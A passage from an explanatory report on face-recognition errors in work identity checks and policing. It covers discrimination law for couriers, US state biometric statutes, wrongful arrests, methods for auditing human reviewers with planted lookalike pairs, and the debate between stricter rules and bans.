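The platform would then have to prove that the check was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. She doesn't have to explain why the software fails her group more often. In Essop v Home Office (2017), ethnic-minority and older civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than others, for reasons nobody could identify. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to prove the reason.

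A courier needs evidence of the gap in error rates between groups, and the platform usually holds it. In a hypothetical example, a check wrongly rejects 1.2% of Black couriers and 0.4% of white couriers. A union testing 50 volunteers from each group would expect less than one wrongful rejection in either group, so it would be very unlikely to detect the difference. The platform's own records of 50,000 couriers from each group would show about 600 wrongful rejections of Black couriers and 200 of white couriers.

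A tribunal should compare both the pass rates and the failure rates in those records. Black couriers fail three times as often as white couriers, and those who fail may lose their income. The difference looks much smaller if the platform reports only the pass rates, which are 98.8% for Black couriers and 99.6% for white couriers.

An employer's refusal to provide the figures may itself help a worker show discrimination. The EU's highest court held in Meister (2012) that an employer's refusal to give a rejected applicant any information can be one of the facts that suggest discrimination. British law also shifts the burden of proof to the employer once there are facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination.

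The third point can be hard to prove even when the group figures are strong. Uber said that human reviewers, not the software, had failed Manjang after looking at a dark photograph. If so, evidence that the software was biased would not have won his claim by itself. He could still have argued that the whole process, including the reviewers, disadvantaged Black couriers. If dark selfies cause more failures among people with darker skin, poor light may be part of that disadvantage rather than an innocent alternative explanation.

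Manjang's complaint that Uber asked him for selfies more often than it asked his white colleagues was a different claim, direct discrimination, for which he would have had to show that Uber treated him less favourably because of his race. The settlement left all of this undecided, although the title of Irwin Mitchell's *Uber Eats compensates driver after its AI facial recognition tool discriminated* presents his allegation as fact.

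If a claim reaches the question of justification, preventing account sharing is clearly a legitimate aim, but it is harder to decide whether the platform could have achieved it with less harm. A platform will find it difficult to defend suspending people over one failed selfie when a ten-minute video call would settle the matter. It cannot escape the claim by blaming the vendor, because it chose to make the check a condition of work.

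Couriers may also have to prove that the law covers them. The Equality Act's employment provisions protect people who contract to do work personally, and a platform may argue that a courier who can send a substitute has not agreed to do that. This argument is harder for platforms to make in EU member states, because the EU's Race Equality Directive covers access to self-employment as well as employment.

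### American state laws

Several American states regulate the scan itself or discrimination by automated systems. These rules are in force:

| State | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Biometric Information Privacy Act | Written notice and a signed release before collecting a scan of someone's face | An employer can make signing a condition of the job |
| Texas | Notice and consent before capturing face geometry for a commercial purpose | Only the state attorney general can sue |
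| Colorado, since July 2025 | Consent, which an employer can demand only for certain purposes | Those purposes include secure access, clocking in and out, and safety |
| Maryland | A signed waiver before using face recognition to create a template in a job interview | It covers only interviews |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, since January 2026 | Notice when an employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline or dismissal, and no discriminatory effect | It gives no general right to a human review |
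| California, since October 2025 | Regulations apply employment-discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep records for four years | They give no general right to a human decision |

The first Illinois law is powerful because people can sue under it, for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But it mainly protects people whose employer failed to ask before scanning them. A courier who signed the release and then lost her account because of a false non-match has no claim under it for the mistake.

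New Jersey is considering broader protection. Bill A4981 would require meaningful human oversight of automated employment decisions and let workers challenge adverse ones. Employers would also have to get independent assessments of their systems and give workers advance notice. A legislative committee discussed the bill in November 2026 but did not vote on it, according to Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*. The committee advanced three other AI bills that day, on insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgages, but these would not help someone who fails a face check at work.

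### Workers with no right to a review

In most American states, a private employer can reject or dismiss someone over a failed face check without having anyone recheck the result, unless a contract or union agreement prevents it. Washington and Minnesota give ride-hailing drivers ways to appeal when a company deactivates them, but food couriers and warehouse workers cannot rely on those rules. They may still have a discrimination claim, but pursuing one is a slow and expensive way to correct an error.

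European law has a gap too, because Article 22 and its British replacement regulate only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If a recruiter in France carefully compares an applicant's selfie with her passport and wrongly decides that they show different people, Article 22 does not entitle the applicant to a second opinion. The Platform Work Directive would help her only if she had applied to a platform and software had supported the decision.

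Britain has no equivalent of the directive. An employee there may be able to claim unfair dismissal if she has worked long enough to qualify, but a self-employed courier cannot. If a person at the platform really did consider her case, she has no general legal right to have anyone reconsider it. She can ask for the photographs, and if the company has recorded that somebody else used her account, she can demand that it correct the record. That may persuade the company to reopen her account, but data-protection law doesn't guarantee that she will get her work back.

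## Checking whether the safeguards work

A rule that requires a review or further evidence protects people only if staff follow it. Police forces have often failed to follow theirs, and few keep records that would show how often this happens.

### How often police break their own rules

*Arrested by AI* (The Washington Post, 2025) identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of those departments gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the remaining 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

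That is 65% of the departments whose records the reporters could judge. Among all 40 that shared records, the share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%, depending on what the other 17 did. These figures do not show what share of arrests lacked evidence, because a department with one such arrest in a hundred counts the same as one that never corroborates a match.

One of the people arrested was Christopher Gatlin, whom police in the St. Louis area accused of assaulting a security guard. In its policy, the city warned officers that face-recognition results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for a decision. But police relied on a search with a blurred image and a lineup in which a detective steered the guard, who had a brain injury, towards Gatlin's photograph. The lead detective later admitted in court that this was not a reliable way to identify someone.

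British police have had similar trouble. In December 2025 the Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID* reported that police were confident that their training and processes protected the public from the software's bias. The government also asked the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check. According to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in spring 2026 and found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on a match and acted inappropriately. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* adds that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match.

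The Home Office also surveyed 779 users of the national database. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year, and about a third either wrongly thought a match counts as evidence of identification or were unsure (Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*). Only 13% of eligible users answered, so the results may not be typical. But the data-protection regulator also called for better training after auditing five forces (Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*), and a Scottish review told Police Scotland to work out what training its staff needed (Computer Weekly).

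Typical courses do little to make people better at comparing faces, but they could still teach officers the much simpler lesson that a match is not evidence.

### Why nobody knows how many people police have wrongly arrested

*More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 people whom American police had wrongly arrested after false matches by April 2026. The ACLU's complaint for Robert Dillon raised the count to 15 that June. Alain Vizcay Osorio is not on the April list, so if his allegations are true, the number is probably at least 16.

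Counts of wrongful arrests differ partly because people define the error differently. In January 2025, the Post counted eight, including the arrest of Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail in Miami over a fraudulent cheque. The software had correctly identified him as the man in the bank's video, but he was cashing a legitimate cheque, and a bank investigator had sent police the wrong clip. The ACLU leaves him out because it lists only people arrested after incorrect results.

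The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a similar case. Jacksonville deputies arrested a supermarket manager, whom the Trib calls Nick, for trying to entice a child online. Someone else had pretended to be Nick and sent his photographs to an undercover officer. Both arrests should count as errors in a test of how police act on matches, even though neither would in a test of the software.

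Counts also lag behind events. Eleven of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's list took place before the Post published its investigation, but the Post counted only seven, not including Vernau. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, but her case was added to the list nearly five years later.

A wrongful arrest is counted only if somebody discovers both that the police had the wrong person and that a face search led to him. Police can easily leave out the second fact. The complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". At the time of the Post's report, only seven states had laws that explicitly required disclosure of the search. Some innocent defendants may plead guilty, and prosecutors may drop a case without saying why. Someone who has had an arrest erased from his record also has good reason not to talk to reporters. The published cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows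 how many more there are.

### What to log and how to test reviewers

South Wales Police say that their use of the technology has never led to a wrongful arrest and has produced no false alerts for several years, according to Computer Weekly. That may be true, but a force can know it only if it finds out what happened after every match. For each search it should record:

- who asked for it and why, with the image, gallery, threshold and software version;
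- every candidate the software returned, or that it returned nobody;
- each reviewer's first answer and how long it took;
- any evidence that does not depend on the person's face, and when police obtained it;
- whether police arrested anyone, and how and why the case ended.

The last entry is the hardest to complete, because a prosecutor may drop a case months after the detective has moved on. Someone should be assigned to ask about every open case each quarter. If a case was dropped, the entry should give the reason, since prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people when a witness withdraws.

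The log records what reviewers decided, but not whether they were right. An auditor can check this by mixing test pairs in with the real ones, knowing in advance whether each test pair shows the same person. She can use lookalikes and true pairs, as in the test for choosing reviewers, but should blur and shrink some of the photographs until they resemble the force's camera stills. Reviewers should know that the force runs such tests but not which cases are tests, and the auditor must remove the test pairs before an investigator acts on them.

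A platform should also plant pairs of photographs that show the same genuine courier but that its software wrongly rejected, because closing an honest courier's account is the mistake it most needs to catch. It can then offer identity checks to a random sample of people who lost their accounts and never appealed.

Outsiders can use the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) to judge whether police use of face recognition in England and Wales is ethical and lawful. A force that passes a legal check still needs to know how many lookalikes its reviewers wrongly accept as matches.

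### An audit with invented numbers

In one year, a force's reviewers judged 1,000 real candidates and rejected 100 of them. An inspector can't tell from this 10% rejection rate alone whether the reviewers approve almost anything the software returns or whether they had little to reject because nearly all the candidates were the right person.

The auditor had planted 100 lookalikes and 100 true pairs. Reviewers rejected 85 of the lookalikes and five of the true pairs. From these figures she can estimate *w*, the share of real candidates who were the wrong person:

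$$r = w\,s + (1-w)\,e \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{r-e}{s-e} = \frac{0.10-0.05}{0.85-0.05} \approx 6\%$$

Here *r*, *s* and *e* are the shares of real candidates, planted lookalikes and true pairs that reviewers rejected. About 63 of the 1,000 real candidates were probably wrong, and reviewers approved about nine of those.

A neighbouring force also rejected 100 of its 1,000 candidates, but its reviewers caught only 17 of 100 planted lookalikes and rejected 3 of 100 true pairs. By the same formula, half its candidates, or 500, were wrong, and reviewers approved about 415 of those. So careful reviewers with good software and careless reviewers with a poor candidate list can both reject 10%.

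The gap between catching 85 lookalikes and catching 17 is far too large to be chance. The estimates of *w* are much less certain because there were so few planted pairs. The first force's share of wrong candidates could plausibly be anything from zero to about 9%, and the second's from about 9% to 91%. The formula also assumes that the planted pairs are as hard to judge as the real ones. The auditor therefore also has to look at what happened to real people.

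She starts with how long the first force's reviewers took. Most spent about a minute on each face, but two usually answered within ten seconds. Those two caught only eight of the 20 lookalikes planted among their cases, while their colleagues caught 77 of 80. The two reviewers' speed and missed lookalikes together are a good reason to take them off reviews and have somebody else check the candidates they approved.

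Police arrested 240 of the people whose matches the reviewers had approved. Forty-eight of their cases are still open. In the 192 that have ended, courts convicted 150 people, six others proved that they had been somewhere else, and prosecutors dropped 36 cases without giving a reason. At least 3% of the finished cases were therefore wrongful arrests. If all 36 unexplained cases also involved innocent people, the figure would be 22%. The force should publish both numbers and ask the prosecutors why they dropped the 36 cases. If many of those people were innocent, the planted pairs were probably too easy, or some of the images showed the wrong man, as in Vernau's case.

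Finally, the auditor picks 60 of the 240 arrest files at random and crosses out everything that depends on the suspect's appearance. In 12 files, this leaves no evidence that police had before the arrest. Some of those 12 people may be guilty, but the officers broke the rule. If the sample is typical, about 48 of the 240 arrests lacked independent evidence, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 76. The force should read the other 180 files, because one of them may concern an innocent person who is still in jail.

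### The British one-per-cent rule

British forces have to audit only 1% of their search records. According to police chiefs' council figures reported by LBC, two forces had audited the required number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two auditors could not get into the database, and 22 forces sent an incomplete return or none.

Even a force that complies could miss a serious problem. If it ran 1,000 searches, it would read ten files. If officers had mishandled one case in 20, ten files chosen at random would include no mishandled cases about 60% of the time. Many of the ten would also concern searches that led nowhere. Auditors would use their time better by reading the file on every search that led to an arrest.

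### Publishing errors and deciding when to stop

At least once a year, a force should publish how many searches it ran, how many arrests followed, how many of the people arrested were innocent and how many cases ended without a known reason. It should break these figures down by ethnic group. Forces that check most thoroughly for errors will probably report the most, so anyone comparing forces should ask a force that reports none how it checked.

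A force should also decide in advance what would make it stop, because it is harder to be strict once an audit threatens particular cases. The force in the example might have adopted these rules:

- If more than 5% of arrest files lack independent evidence, stop all new searches except in emergencies.
- If a reviewer misses too many planted lookalikes, stop using her reviews until she passes a new test.
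- If the vendor changes the software, or anyone changes the threshold, test the new version before using it.
- If the force has no working auditor, run no searches.

It would have to stop under the first rule, since 12 files in 60 is 20%. The 5% limit is a judgment, and a force could reasonably choose a lower one. Someone outside the detective units should decide whether to resume, because those units will be under pressure to get their searches back.

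### What changed in Detroit

Detroit police used face recognition nine times in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. That is 91% less than in 2023, which implies about 100 searches that year. There were 28 in 2024. The department attributes the fall to the stricter policy it adopted in August 2024 under its settlement with Robert Williams. A federal court can enforce the settlement for four years (ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*), so the department has a stronger reason to comply than if it alone enforced the policy.

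The new policy cannot explain the whole fall in searches, which must have begun before the policy took effect. At the 2023 pace, police would have run about 58 searches by the end of July 2024, but they ran only 28 in the entire year. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the police chief had already announced tougher rules in August 2023, after Porcha Woodruff's case became public. Lawsuits and publicity may also have made officers more reluctant to search.

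Fewer searches put fewer innocent people at risk, but each search is not necessarily more accurate than before. One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, compared with possible matches in 60% of the 115 requests in 2020. The drop is too large to be chance, but its cause is unclear. Police may now use the software only when the images are very poor, or analysts may be more willing to reject weak candidates.

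Detroit has had no known wrongful arrest since Woodruff's, but this is also weak evidence that the rules work. Police made three known wrongful arrests between 2019 and early 2023. If they ran about 100 searches a year in that period, roughly one search in 140 led to a known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have had about a three in four chance of leading to none, even if the new rules had not made searches any safer. A case may also take years to become public.

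The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It has completed the audit of past warrants that the settlement required, but could not immediately supply a summary of the findings. Those findings would be more useful than the search totals, because they could show how often officers sought a warrant without independent evidence.

### Better policing, stricter rules or a ban

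Police and vendors argue that officers cause the errors, and that the errors are few compared with the crimes solved. In Miami, about 2,500 searches led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Gikay (2026), a legal academic, told the Home Office that the technology had proved effective in catching suspects and people wanted by the courts. HMICFRS says that searches have reduced the need to circulate people's pictures in media appeals.

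Witnesses also misidentify suspects, and police might rely on them more if they gave up face recognition. The Post cites a database of American exonerations since 1989 in which mistaken witnesses contributed to 986 of the wrongful convictions, more than a quarter of the total. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* argues that the Post's own findings show police were at fault, because they failed to check alibis and ignored obvious physical differences. More accurate software would not have protected Vernau or Nick.

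Police have not kept the records needed to support the claim that errors are few. HMICFRS found that British forces generally could not show that searches had improved their performance, and the government keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live recognition (Biometric Update). The Miami figures do not show the outcome of up to 136 arrests. Dividing the 15 known wrongful arrests by all searches would understate the risk, because many searches lead to no arrest and many wrongful arrests may never come to light. If officers are to blame for wrongful arrests, that is a reason to control how they use the software.

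Reformers want enforceable rules. INCLO, an international network of civil-liberties groups, calls in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* for corroboration requirements "with legal teeth" and for courts to exclude evidence from searches that police concealed. Big Brother Watch says there may be a place for searches of recorded images if the law limits them as it limits DNA and fingerprints. Police in Detroit changed how they worked under pressure from a lawsuit, which gives reformers some support. But a court can exclude evidence only in a case that reaches it. Someone whom police release after ten hours, or who accepts a plea deal, may never get a hearing about the search. An outside body would have to read the files in such cases. The independent watchdog promised in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) could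 do this.

Those who want a ban doubt that any rule will be enough. In several cases, every safeguard failed in turn. In Nick's case, a judge signed the warrant and prosecutors pursued the charges, although police had not done the basic work that could have led them to the real culprit. The ACLU argues that further steps can make things worse, for example when a lineup makes a false match look stronger. More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, according to Yu and Wessler.

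Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police use is too dangerous whether or not the software is accurate. Error-free software would still let police identify people wherever a camera recorded them.

Police would lose some correct leads under a ban, and they could get around a local ban by asking another agency to search. Detroit already has an agreement that lets the state police run searches for it.

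### Can human review make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. Requiring it can then do harm, he wrote, because it makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to use and lets agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Thames Valley Police defended Alvi Choudhury's arrest by pointing to its officers' own visual assessment, which fits this concern.

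Green wanted an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that using the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports the agency's planned human oversight. The public should then have a chance to examine and reject the proposal. He did not conclude that governments should let software decide alone.

One reply is that organisations can plan for fallible reviewers. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes borrowing from democratic government, which uses measures such as collective decisions, transparency and accountability to limit the damage unreliable officials can do. Another reply is that imperfect review can still help. Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers caught most of even the hardest false matches, and police who also insisted on independent evidence would catch some of the rest.

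Neither reply fully answers Green, because a force may adopt human review and skip the other safeguards. His test is still fair, and a force can try to meet it by planting lookalikes and publishing how many its reviewers approve. A force that won't do this should not cite human review as a reason to trust its searches.

### Facts that would decide between them

| What to measure | Result that would support continued use | Result that would support a ban |
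|---|---|---|
| How often arrests after a match are wrongful, compared with arrests after a witness's tip | No more often | Much more often, even when police had other evidence |
| How many planted lookalikes reviewers approve in their ordinary work | Few | Many, even after testing and blind review |
| How many arrest files contain independent evidence once a court can enforce the rule | Nearly all | Little more than before |
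| How many serious crimes police solve only because of a search | Many | Few |

If police collect independent evidence only when a court can make them, that would support the reformers' view over the view that better training is enough.

The number of crimes solved only because of a search is the hardest to measure, because detectives may credit the search with finding a suspect they would have found anyway. A police force could delay the search by a month in a random half of its non-urgent cases while detectives tried other methods. If they identified nearly as many culprits in those cases by the end of the month as in the other half, the searches would be adding little.

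Until police have such figures, the case for using face recognition is strongest for serious crimes with few other leads. It is weak for shoplifting, where a wrongful arrest can easily do more harm than the theft. Detroit has limited its searches to violent crimes and home invasions since 2019. Someone who objects to police being able to identify anyone on camera could reasonably want a ban even if all four results favoured continued use.
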